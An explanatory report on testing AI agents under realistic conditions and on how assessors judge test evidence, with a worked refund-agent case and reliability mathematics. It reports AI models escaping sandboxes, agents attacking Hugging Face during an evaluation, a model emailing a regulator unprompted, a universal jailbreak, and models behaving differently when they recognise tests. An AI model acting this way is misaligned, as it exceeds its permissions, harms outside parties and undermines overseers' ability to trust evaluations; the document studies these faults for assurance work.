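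Agents are harder to test realistically because their work depends on files, websites and other programs that change all the time. Letting an unreleased model act on real systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model simulate the result of each tool call, and tried this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff using Codex. The second model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time and a database of past tool results, and it had read-only access to network services.

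A judge model had to pick which of two endings to a session was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, the researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge for eight rounds, while also making the judge stricter. The simulator and the judge were also both versions of GPT-5.4, so an unrelated judge might still see a difference.

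### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outside evaluators seldom have access to users' conversations with a developer's models. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ask whether public conversations could be used instead. OpenAI tested this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. In 2023 and 2024, WildChat's creators gave people free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish their conversations.

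With WildChat, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data. The researchers correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could use WildChat for a rough comparison, but would be wrong about one time in three. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's chain of thought. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference could have been due to chance.

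WildChat may also work better for OpenAI than for its competitors, because the conversations in it were with OpenAI's models. Ordinary conversations from 2023 include few examples of agents working for hours in a company's files, so Williams and colleagues want separate checks before anyone uses public data to assess agents.

### Making invented scenarios more realistic

Some dangers rarely come up in real conversations, so testers still have to invent scenarios. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of making Petri's scenarios more convincing.

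One way to make tests more realistic was to spend more computation on each step. The model running the test, called the auditor, drafts its next message or tool result. A copy of the tested model then explains how to make the draft look more like real use, and the auditor revises it. Another copy compares the two versions and keeps the more realistic one. In the main experiment, the auditor began each step with four drafts, revised each twice in this way, and used the winner of a knockout tournament among them.

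The other method was to run the tested model inside real agent software, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, while intercepting the messages between them. The model then receives the same instructions, tool descriptions and reminders as it would in real use.

Ahlqvist and colleagues measured realism by asking the tested model whether a test transcript or a real one seemed more realistic. The score is the share of comparisons in which the model chose the test transcript, so 50% would mean it couldn't tell the two apart.

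| Tested model | All scenarios: ordinary → extra computation | Coding scenarios: ordinary → real software |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 26% | 9% → 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% → 23% | 1% → 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% → 7% | 2% → 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% → 6% | 0.1% → 3% |

Both methods helped, and combining them in the coding scenarios gave the best result for every model, but no result came close to 50%. Of the gains from real software in the table, only those for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. Some of the remaining gap comes from the tasks, because these tests mostly involve dramatic situations that are rare in ordinary use. But when the researchers re-created 50 real programming tasks, so that the test and the real use involved the same task, the best score from either method alone was still below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. This result is worse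 than UK AISI's near-chance scores on the same kind of comparison, with newer models and different real transcripts.

The extra computation also changed what the tests measured. Petri starts each test from a written instruction about what to look for, and the more the auditor revised its drafts, the further it tended to depart from that instruction. On a scale from 0 to 1, adherence to the instruction fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5, whose feedback often overlooked the purpose of the test. The realism gains remained in the tests that followed their instructions, so departing from the instructions does not explain the gains.

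Realistic scenarios also revealed different faults. Signs of worrying behaviour became more common in three of the models and less common in GPT-5.5. In the ordinary scenarios, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator after finding evidence of wrongdoing when nobody in the company was available to help. The realistic versions seldom created that situation. Sonnet 4.6 refused openly harmful requests in the ordinary scenarios but went along with harm that was part of routine work. An assurer would want to know about both kinds of fault, so replacing the ordinary scenarios altogether would lose useful information.

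Copies of the tested model provide both the feedback and the score, so some of the improvement may reflect what that particular model rates as realistic. A model could also, in principle, influence its own test in order to pass, although the researchers saw no sign of this.

### Shadow running, limited release and field trials

Live service provides the most realistic test conditions, and a company can introduce a new system to it in stages. In shadow running, the new system receives the same live cases as the current one, but nobody acts on its output. The refund company could send each customer's message to both the human agent handling the case and the new AI agent, then compare their decisions. This tests the AI agent on today's mix of customers instead of last month's, with no risk of a wrong payment as long as the AI agent can't access the payment system.

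Shadow running shares a weakness with deployment simulation, because the customer answers only the human. If the AI agent would have asked for a photograph of the damaged parcel but the human didn't, no photograph arrives, and the agent must make its next decision from a conversation it would not have had. Shadow running therefore suits single decisions better than negotiations. The human can also be wrong, so someone has to examine the cases where the two disagree and check some of those where they agree.

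A limited release lets the new system act, but only for some users, with restricted permissions and close monitoring. It shows how people respond to the system and what happens afterwards, such as whether a customer who was refused a refund comes back with a different story. OpenAI's long-running model passed the earlier tests, but during limited use by staff it left its sandbox to submit results to a public contest. OpenAI reports that it built new tests from such failures, and that improving the model's results on them also made it safer in use. This is some evidence that the new tests measured something relevant, though OpenAI gives no figures linking test results to safety in use.

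A small trial without incidents is weak evidence of safety because it can easily miss a rare fault. The users may also differ from typical customers. Employees know the system is new, often understand its limits, and have little reason to cheat their own company. Choosing customers at random would give a more representative sample, and comparing them with customers who still deal with human staff would show how much the agent changed the outcome.

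In a field trial, researchers put a system to work for an extended period in a real setting they have arranged. Reflection and the evaluation company Andon Labs have Beam running a vending business in the cafeteria of Reflection's New York office. Beam sets prices, finds suppliers, arranges deliveries and talks to customers over Slack. Spending caps and human approval of bank transfers limit what it can do, so the researchers record what it attempts as well as what it achieves. They plan to count how often people have to intervene, and to look for attempts to deceive people, get around controls or gather more resources than the business needs.

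The trial adds real suppliers, money and delays, which a simulated shop can only imitate. It also runs for weeks, so the effects of small decisions can build up. In a later stage, Beam will run a closed economy in which some participants may be hostile. Reflection had published no results by November 2026. A single business in an AI company's cafeteria also can't show how often a fault would occur elsewhere. A model might well suspect that a shop run by an AI, with AI researchers as customers, is an experiment.

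### Privacy, access and control

A company that tests with real conversations uses people's messages for a purpose they may not have had in mind. Williams and colleagues automatically removed account details and identifying information, and published only totals and comparisons. Excluding people who object is right, but it makes the sample less representative if those people use the system differently. The refund company would face the same choice with customers who mention an illness or a debt to explain why they need the money.

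Privacy restrictions also prevent outsiders from repeating the work. Ahlqvist and colleagues used Claude Code sessions that people had donated for internal use only, so they released their software and the WildChat conversations but not those sessions. UK AISI had used its own staff's records, which covered little beyond the work of a government research institute.

A developer can instead let outsiders assess its models. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements for four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, with access to some internal resources, including training data and monitoring systems. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's team of six will spend four months there and will check, among other claims, that models have not tried to subvert their developers' intentions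 during internal use. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Access to what models did in ordinary use is the most important part for judging realism, because an assessor who sees only the developer's tests can't compare them with that use.

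Realistic conditions are also harder to control. Researchers can change one sentence in a laboratory test and run the case again, but in service the customers, the instructions and the model may all change in the same week. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's time in service than between successive models, but updates to the system prompt and other adjustments made this hard to interpret. Andon Labs plans to recover some control after the vending trial by turning selected moments into simulations that it can run many times with different models and safeguards.

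### When a test reaches outsiders

Realistic tests can harm people who haven't agreed to take part. In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that tests they had believed to be isolated had reached real organisations. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by Claude models during cybersecurity exercises. Earlier that month, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, had disclosed an attack on its own systems, and OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out during a cybersecurity evaluation. In August, METR reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack.

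Realism makes such accidents harder to prevent. If test designers succeed in making an invented company look real, a model that ends up in a real company's systems will have trouble noticing the difference and may reasonably assume that it is still in the exercise. Falsely telling the model that it has no internet access reinforces that assumption. The isolation therefore has to work whatever the model believes, and somebody other than the model has to check it before and during each run.

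The precautions depend on the claim being tested. A test of whether a model can carry out an attack needs realistic targets but no outside connection, so sealing it off loses little. A test of how an agent deals with real suppliers must involve real suppliers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes containing models in sandboxes during research, testing and closely monitoring them during internal use, and adding protection against misuse at public release. This order makes sense because each stage exposes more people to the model's mistakes. The refund company could likewise start with shadow running, then let the agent pay small refunds to a few customers who know it is a trial. Staff would be ready to correct the agent's mistakes, and a separate system would cap what it can pay.

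## How an assurer checks a test report against the intended use

Each time the refund company gives its agent more customers or a higher payment limit, someone has to decide whether the test results justify the change. The assurer usually gets the report when the tests are over and she can no longer influence them. She can still work out what the results support by following eight steps:

1. Restate the claim, with the use and conditions it covers and the failure rate the company can tolerate.
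2. Trace each important number in the report to the raw results.
3. List the test conditions and the service conditions side by side.
4. For each difference, ask which way it could bias the result and what evidence shows that it doesn't matter.
5. Ask for proof that the test detects known faults.
6. Rerun a sample of the cases.
7. Look for runs that the team left out or repeated.
8. Give a verdict.

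### Restating the claim and recounting the results

The refund company concludes in its report that the agent is "ready for launch", which is too vague to check. The assurer reads the launch plan and writes a claim she can check: in its first year, with the company's ordinary customers, a refund limit of $1,000 and no payment filter, the agent will make an unauthorised refund in fewer than one conversation in 3,000. She should write the claim before reading the results, because afterwards she may be tempted to trim it to fit them. The company can ask for a narrower claim later, as long as everyone can see that it has changed.

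The claim depends mainly on the finding of zero unauthorised refunds in 10,000 conversations. To check that count herself, the assurer asks for the logs, the graders' instructions and individual decisions, and the records of any safeguard that was running. If she finds 10,300 conversations, someone has to explain the extra 300.

### The comparison table

The assurer fills in the next table from the logs and the launch plan. She should not rely on the report for either column, because its writers may not know what has changed since the test.

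| Condition | In the test | In service | How it could affect the result | Evidence on file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Last month's | This month's | Either way | None |
| System prompt | The refund policy | The policy, plus a request to keep customers happy | Agent looks safer than it is | None |
| Payment system | Mock, always responds | Real, sometimes times out | Agent looks safer than it is | None |
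| Refund limit | $100 | $1,000 | Test understates the cost of a mistake | None |
| Payment filter | On | Off | Agent looks safer than it is | A log of blocked payments |
| Long conversations with several tools | 1% of cases | 10% of cases | Agent looks safer if it fails more often in these | Separate results for each type |
| Customers | Invented by the testers | Some confused, persistent or dishonest | Agent probably looks safer than it is | None |
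| Passing a case to staff | Not possible | Possible | Agent looks less safe than it is | None |
| Signs of a test | Order numbers like 12345 | None | Either way | None |

Running the same cases under both conditions will often show whether a difference matters. To test the new system prompt, the team could run 500 conversations with each version and compare the number of failures. But if neither version fails, the team learns only that both failure rates are probably below 0.6% (3/500), which is 18 times the rate the company can tolerate. The team would learn more from cases hard enough to make the agent fail sometimes, since any effect of the new prompt would then show up in the number of failures.

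The company could also remove a difference between the test and the launch by changing the launch. Leaving the filter on would take less work than proving that the agent doesn't need it.

An assurer should not assume that differences between the test and real use cancel out merely because one raises the risk and another lowers it. The company might say that staff will catch whatever mistakes the new prompt causes. If nobody has measured either effect, she has no reason to think they are equal.

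### Known faults, reruns and missing runs

She then asks whether the team put deliberately faulty agents and doctored conversations through the test, and what happened. If nobody tried this, the test may have found no failures only because it can't detect them.

Checking a random sample of records can easily miss rare errors, though it works well for common ones. If the graders got 5% of the conversations wrong, checking 60 records would give the assurer a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. If they got one in 1,000 wrong, her chance would be only 6%. She should therefore also read every record of the kinds where a missed failure is most likely, such as disputed payments and crashed runs.

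An assurer can read old records to check whether the graders were right, and run the cases again to check whether the agent still behaves as the report describes. A language model's wording varies from run to run, so she should compare failure rates instead of individual replies. She should also avoid identifying herself as an assurer. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes experiments in which the research lab Transluce changed who the user appeared to be but kept the task the same. The models tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effect was small on average, but she can easily avoid it by using an ordinary customer's account.

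Repeated runs can make a poor agent look good. An agent that makes an unauthorised refund in 0.03% of conversations has a 5% chance of completing 10,000 conversations without making one. If the team runs the whole test ten times and reports the best result, the chance of a clean report rises to 40%. Teams also have honest reasons to repeat a test, such as checking that a repair worked. But if engineers used the failed cases to repair the agent, passing those cases is weak evidence that it will handle new ones. The University of York therefore wants test data kept separate from the data a model learned from.

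### Four verdicts

An assurer needs at least four verdicts to choose from. If she can only pass or fail a report, she will be tempted to pass a mediocre one because failing it seems harsh.

"Supported" means that the evidence justifies the whole claim. "Supported within narrower limits" means that it justifies a smaller claim, which the assurer writes out in full so that readers know the limits.

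"Not supported" means that the assurer has examined the evidence and it doesn't justify the claim. She should say whether the results contradict the claim or are just too weak to support it. The verdict doesn't mean that the system is dangerous, since a safe system can have a bad test.

"Not assessable" means the assurer couldn't get what she needed to decide. UK AISI was in this position with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this for the launch version, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration. OpenAI may well have been right, but an outsider with only the institute's results could not have known,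 because OpenAI had since changed the safeguards that the institute tested.

Companies have an incentive to treat a finding of "not assessable" as a formality and launch anyway. If they can do that, withholding evidence will be safer for them than disclosing bad evidence. Someone should therefore set the launch requirements before the review, and that finding should not meet them.

### A complete file that earns "not supported"

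Suppose the refund company's file contains everything its launch policy requires: an approved test plan, a full set of logs, the graders' training records, a signed report, a certificate for the company's AI management system and a finished checklist. The team dropped crashed runs and let the head of testing settle disputes between graders, as the plan required. An auditor who checked whether the team had followed the plan would find nothing wrong.

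The assurer reads the filter's log, the 300 crashed runs and the 40 disputed payments, and has independent graders compare the payments with the policy. These numbers are invented, like the rest of the case:

| | Short conversations | Long conversations with several tools |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 10,000 | 300 |
| Crashed and dropped | 100 | 200 |
| Counted in the report | 9,900 | 100 |
| Unauthorised refunds in the report | 0 | 0 |
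| Conversations with a forbidden payment that the filter blocked | 3 | 3 |
| Conversations with a disputed payment that broke the policy | 2 | 0 |
| Failures if there had been no filter | 5 (0.05%) | 3 (1%) |

The report counted blocked payments as passes because no money left the company. All three failures in long conversations were in runs that crashed. The filter rejected a payment, the agent kept retrying it, and the run reached its time limit. The team had dropped crashed runs, which removed the long conversations in which the agent behaved worst.

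If short conversations make up 90% of use and long ones 10%, the failure rate without the filter is 90% × 0.05% plus 10% × 1%, or 0.145%. That is about one conversation in 690. Eight failures are too few for a precise figure, and the crashed runs might have produced more failures if they had continued. The assurer could write:

> The evidence does not support the claim of fewer than one unauthorised refund in 3,000 conversations. The logs show eight forbidden payments in 10,300 conversations, and a filter that will be off in service stopped six of them. Weighted by expected use, the eight payments give a rate of about one in 690 conversations. The model version and system prompt have also changed since the test, and the file contains no evidence about the effect of these changes.

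The company could narrow the intended use to match the test more closely by launching the tested version with the tested prompt, leaving the filter on, keeping the $100 limit and sending long conversations to staff. The two disputed payments would then be the only known failures in 10,000 short conversations, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.063%. The assurer might accept a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,500 short conversations once she had evidence about payment timeouts and real customers. The test results would still not support the original target of one in 3,000.

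### How the rules separate a good test from a good result

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has a job similar to the assurer's. The director, a civilian whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent, oversees operational testing independently of the officials who buy weapons. A major weapon system must complete this testing before it can go beyond a small initial production run. The law's definition of operational testing, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§139 Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, is a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether the equipment is effective and suitable for "typical military users".

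The Director must approve the adequacy of the test plan in writing before testing starts. Under section 4171, in govinfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the Director then reports whether the testing was adequate and, separately, whether the results confirm that "the items or components actually tested" are effective and suitable for combat. If a weapon did well in an inadequate test, the Director would have to report both facts. The words "actually tested" also limit the finding to the version that was tested.

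Other parts of the law resemble steps in the assurer's procedure. An assessment based only on computer models, simulation or programme documents doesn't count as operational testing. The Director can see any department record the job requires, and reports each year on waivers and departures from test plans. The contractor's employees may not take part in the test, unless the Pentagon plans for them to operate, maintain or support the system in combat. In that case, leaving them out would make the test less realistic.

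The Pentagon can't make the final decision on full production until Congress has the Director's report, but it can go ahead even if the report is unfavourable. The report may also come after a decision to use the system in operations, if that decision is made before the one on full production. The law still makes it difficult to present a completed test as a successful one.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) includes similar requirements for the developers of the most powerful models. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Evaluations under the code need internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, and a developer can support its case for external validity by documenting how the test environment differs from real use. The assurer's comparison table also lists these differences, and adds a column for evidence that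 each one doesn't matter.

AMLAS, a method from the University of York for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems, starts earlier. Developers write requirements for their data, under headings that include relevance, completeness and balance, and justify them for the intended use. They then check the data against those requirements. Under AMLAS, the refund team would have had to justify, before running any conversations, why only 300 of the 10,300 it planned were long.

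### What access the checks need

For most of these steps, the assurer needs more than the report. She needs the settings used in the test and at launch to fill in the comparison table, and the tested version to rerun cases. To find missing runs, she needs a list of every run, preferably from a system that the testers can't edit. If the model may recognise tests, she also needs its chain of thought and records of ordinary use.

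She also needs to talk to the people who did the work. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with none. In the refund case, the quickest way to learn why 300 runs are missing would be to ask the engineer who dropped them.

An assurer can be short of time as well as documents. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated at the company. They had two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

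Assessors may also need to see unreleased versions of a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version, shortly before release, could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from a model's use inside the company, often long before its release. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do this work, but the argument is sound for claims about internal use. It matters less for the refund company, whose claim concerns only the version that customers will use.

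Assessors also need to keep their test cases secret, because a developer that sees them can train its model on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that MLCommons keeps sets of prompts in reserve for its safety benchmark AILuminate, so that it can change the ones in use. It also quotes Google DeepMind staff on an arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

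### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter published in September 2026 and signed by more than 100 people, calls for several independent organisations to work inside each AI company, with the same access as senior employees who do comparable work. Under its conditions, evaluators would control what they write, speak privately to staff, be protected from retaliation for unflattering findings, and receive pay that doesn't depend on what they find. Many of the signatories run or work for evaluation organisations, so they have an interest in the outcome, but a reader who wanted to trust the results would also want most of these conditions.

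OpenAI's November agreements with Transluce, Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire meet some of these conditions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, to examine how well OpenAI's alignment evaluations detect behaviour such as deception. Transluce staff will see selected evaluations, many transcripts from earlier runs, and the raw chains of thought of a few models. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI. It can ask for more access, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

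Transluce itself says that this isn't comparable to employee-level access. The weak point is that the evaluations are selected. An assessor who sees only some of a developer's evaluations can judge whether those are good, but can't easily tell whether they are typical or what is missing. Publishing the refusals helps because readers will at least know where to be suspicious.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions for the team's four months at OpenAI, all about whether models try to undermine the controls on them. They include whether evaluations can bring out this behaviour and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it, so Apollo will examine the tests as well as the models. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods.

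METR will look for misbehaviour, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey. Goodfire's work is closer to consultancy. Its researchers will study models' internal workings to help with debugging and alignment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that their main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings.

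### Reasons for limiting access, and replies

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would pose security risks, expose intellectual property or be technically infeasible. It approves Transluce's staff in advance, screening for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI told the American broadcaster NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, republished by Boise State Public Radio, 2026). An OpenAI employee added that the assessors are getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company also wants time to fix problems before anyone publishes them.

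A report that explained how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers, and internal messages may contain private information about customers or staff. Even the AI Evaluator Forum's letter allows companies a limited time to remove sensitive material before publication.

Critics object most to the limits on talking to employees. In an NPR report republished by Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that employees help assessors find their blind spots, and that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. Under a further restriction quoted by thezvi, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may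 say so.

Anthropic has reserved the right to remove sensitive or proprietary material from its outside evaluators' reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". She and Chiodo also worry that closer access may make it hard for assessors to criticise company staff with whom they share an office and Friday drinks.

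A company has a much stronger case for keeping sensitive documents from the public than from an assessor, who can read them under a confidentiality agreement. Security concerns can justify limiting how many people see the documents, but it is harder to see why someone cleared to read training data should need approval to talk to the engineer who collected it.

Public readers can't weigh all the evidence, because Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise in internal use, the public may learn least about the models that pose those risks. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report and can act on it, but outsiders will have to trust that it does.

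### Which arrangements ask whether the evidence is adequate

In the White House accord of September 2026, six technology companies promised to have an independent auditor or evaluator check their safeguards. The assessor will determine whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The refund company's filter and its rule for dropping crashed runs both operated as intended throughout the test.

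The accord is voluntary and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, names no common auditor or testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it doesn't define who is qualified or what counts as independence, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different rigour. Customers could also mistake a narrow finding for a general endorsement. Her firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the gap is plain from the accord's wording.

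Illinois has gone further and requires annual independent audits of frontier AI developers. The law, SB 315, also sets rules on access to the audits and on keeping and publishing the results, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. The coalition, which advised on the bill, describes the auditors' job as verifying that a company follows the law and its own safety protocols. By that description, a developer could pass by following a weak protocol. California has created a register of AI auditors and begun work on standards for them, and Virginia is studying whether to license them. Those measures address Desai's question of who is qualified, but not what the auditors should ask.

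| Arrangement | What somebody has to judge or show | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| US weapons-testing law | Whether testing was adequate, and whether the results show that the weapon works | Adequacy |
| EU code of practice | That evaluation results hold outside the test | Adequacy |
| AI Evaluator Forum's letter | The risks of AI systems, and the company's safety practices | Both |
| OpenAI and Transluce | The quality and coverage of selected alignment evaluations | Adequacy, within a narrow scope |
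| OpenAI and Apollo | Four claims about models undermining their controls | Adequacy, within a narrow scope |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in one training run that existing checks may have missed | Adequacy, within a narrow scope |
| White House accord | Whether controls operate as intended | Compliance |
| Illinois SB 315, as the coalition describes it | Whether the developer follows the law and its safety protocols | Compliance |

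Compliance is easier to audit than the adequacy of tests, which may be why lawmakers and companies favour it. An auditor can check today whether a company ran the tests it promised, but there is no agreed standard yet for judging whether those tests were good enough. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still notoriously difficult to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want.

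Checking compliance is still worthwhile, because even an excellent evaluation is no use if a company ignores the result or launches a different version. thezvi complains that none of OpenAI's four assessments will check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. The refund company needs someone to confirm that the filter is still on a month after launch. But if its policy had never required a filter, a compliance auditor would have had no reason to mention one.

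## How to state the uncertainty that remains

Even when an assurer supports a claim within narrower limits, some doubt remains. Whoever decides on the launch needs to know how much doubt there is and what kind, and a phrase such as "95% confidence" describes only part of that.

### Four sources of doubt

| Source of doubt | In the refund agent's test | Would more tests of the same kind reduce it? |
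|---|---|---|
| Too few cases | A rare failure may not have come up | Yes |
| Doubtful match between test and use | Invented customers may give up sooner than real ones | No |
| Unreliable measurement | Graders may miss overpayments | No |
| Failures nobody thought to test | Two customers may claim for the same parcel | Seldom |

A long test can reveal an unforeseen failure by chance, but only if the test conditions allow the failure to occur and somebody looks for problems that aren't on the graders' list. Otherwise, each doubt needs a separate check. Shadow running checks whether test conditions match real use, planted faults check whether the graders catch failures, and a limited release may expose failures that nobody imagined.

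Unforeseen failures are a particular problem with AI. Adelard observes that AI applications generally have no specification of how they should behave, and that the process by which they reach decisions is opaque. Both make it very difficult to list what could go wrong, and a team can't deliberately test for a hazard it hasn't listed.

A confidence interval covers only the first source because the calculation assumes the other three are absent. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, give the example of a system that handles 4,602 test cases without failing. A statistician can claim with 99% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 cases, assuming that the test cases represent real use and the scoring is perfect. If both assumptions hold, the only remaining doubt is about the amount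 of evidence.

If the refund team had 40,000 clean cases instead of 10,000, the upper bound on the failure rate (3/n) would be a quarter as high, but graders who never check amounts would still miss every overpayment.

Measurement can also be unreliable because a record leaves out what kind of failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a self-driving car's safety monitor, which can fail by braking needlessly or by not braking when it should. If the log records only that the monitor failed, an assessor who tries to use it cautiously may still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. The paper's calculations assume that somebody has correctly judged whether each decision was a failure, so doubt about those judgements adds further uncertainty.

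### When the doubt outweighs the measured rate

Suppose an assurer believes there is a probability x that the agent's failure rate is above some level y, and can say nothing more. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, work out the highest chance of failure on the next case that is consistent with this belief. If the rate is no higher than y, which has probability 1 − x, the worst it can be is y itself. If it is higher, the worst it can be is 1, meaning that the agent always fails. So:

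P(failure on the next case) ≤ (1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

If x is 5% and y is 0.3%, the formula gives about 5.3%, nearly all of it from the doubt. Doubling the number of tests would halve y but lower the result only to about 5.1%. The refund agent's original test included so few long conversations that its 10,000 cases were worth no more than 1,000 cases matching real use, so it would have supported a y of 0.3% if those 10,000 cases had really been clean.

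The bound can never be lower than x, the assurer's doubt about her claim. To be sure that the chance of an unauthorised refund in the next conversation is below one in 3,000, she would need more than 99.96% confidence in the claim, however strict it was. For a target of one in 100,000 she would need more than 99.999%, and Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that anyone would believe an expert who said they were that confident.

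Doubt can matter a lot even without this worst case. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to judge the failure rate of a safety system. Three had serious doubts and gave a very high rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that the system failed less than once in 100 uses. Yet their beliefs implied an average rate of about one in 100, because the small chance of a much higher rate raised the average.

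The x in the formula has to be a probability, not a confidence level. To turn a confidence level into a probability about the failure rate, the assurer has to say what she believed before the test. If she considered every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, and was certain that the test conditions matched real use and that the graders missed nothing, then after 1,000 cases with no failures found, the probability of a rate above 0.3% would be about 5%. An assurer who doubts that the conditions matched or that the graders caught every failure should use a larger x.

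### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

A figure of 5.3% looks far too high for an agent with thousands of clean cases, since an agent that always failed could not have passed even one. Under the beliefs just described, the chance of failure on the next case would be only about 0.1%. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, three of whom had derived the bound, agree that it is too conservative to be useful when it rests only on an expert's prior beliefs.

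But clean tests rule out constant failure only if they resembled use. If somebody connects the real payment system wrongly, the agent might pay twice in every conversation after passing every test with the mock one. The way to rule that out is to watch the agent in service. Conservative Bayesian methods combine the few beliefs an assurer can defend with new evidence, and then find the worst result that is consistent with both. For the refund agent, starting from a 5% doubt that the rate is above 0.3%, the method gives:

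| New conversations in service, all without failures | Highest chance of failure in the next one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 0.48% |
| 100 | 0.32% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |

The first few conversations help most because they rule out an agent that nearly always fails. After that, the figure approaches 0.3% but never goes below it, since the assurer has not specified how likely lower rates are. She could add a belief that the agent may have no faults, which is plausible for a simple program whose correctness engineers have largely proved, but hard to defend for a language model.

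*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) replies to critics that the method can be only as conservative as the assessor's beliefs and observations allow, so anyone who finds the result too pessimistic has to state what else they know. That seems right, although it doesn't make those beliefs easier to justify.

It also helps to state a limit on how bad things could be if the main claim is wrong. Strigini (2025) calls this a "backup claim" and suggests that safety analyses often contain unused material that could support one. Suppose the company keeps its payment filter on and can show that the filter stops at least 19 out of 20 forbidden payments, whatever causes them. Even an agent that tried to overpay in every conversation would then succeed in at most 5% of them, and the bound on the next case would fall from 5.3% to about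 0.5% (95% × 0.3% + 5% × 5%).

Multiplying the agent's 0.3% failure rate by the filter's 5%, to get 0.015%, is valid only if the two fail independently. They may not, for example if both misread the same clause of the refund policy. Without evidence of independence, *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses the smaller of the two rates, here 0.3%, as the upper limit on the combined failure rate.

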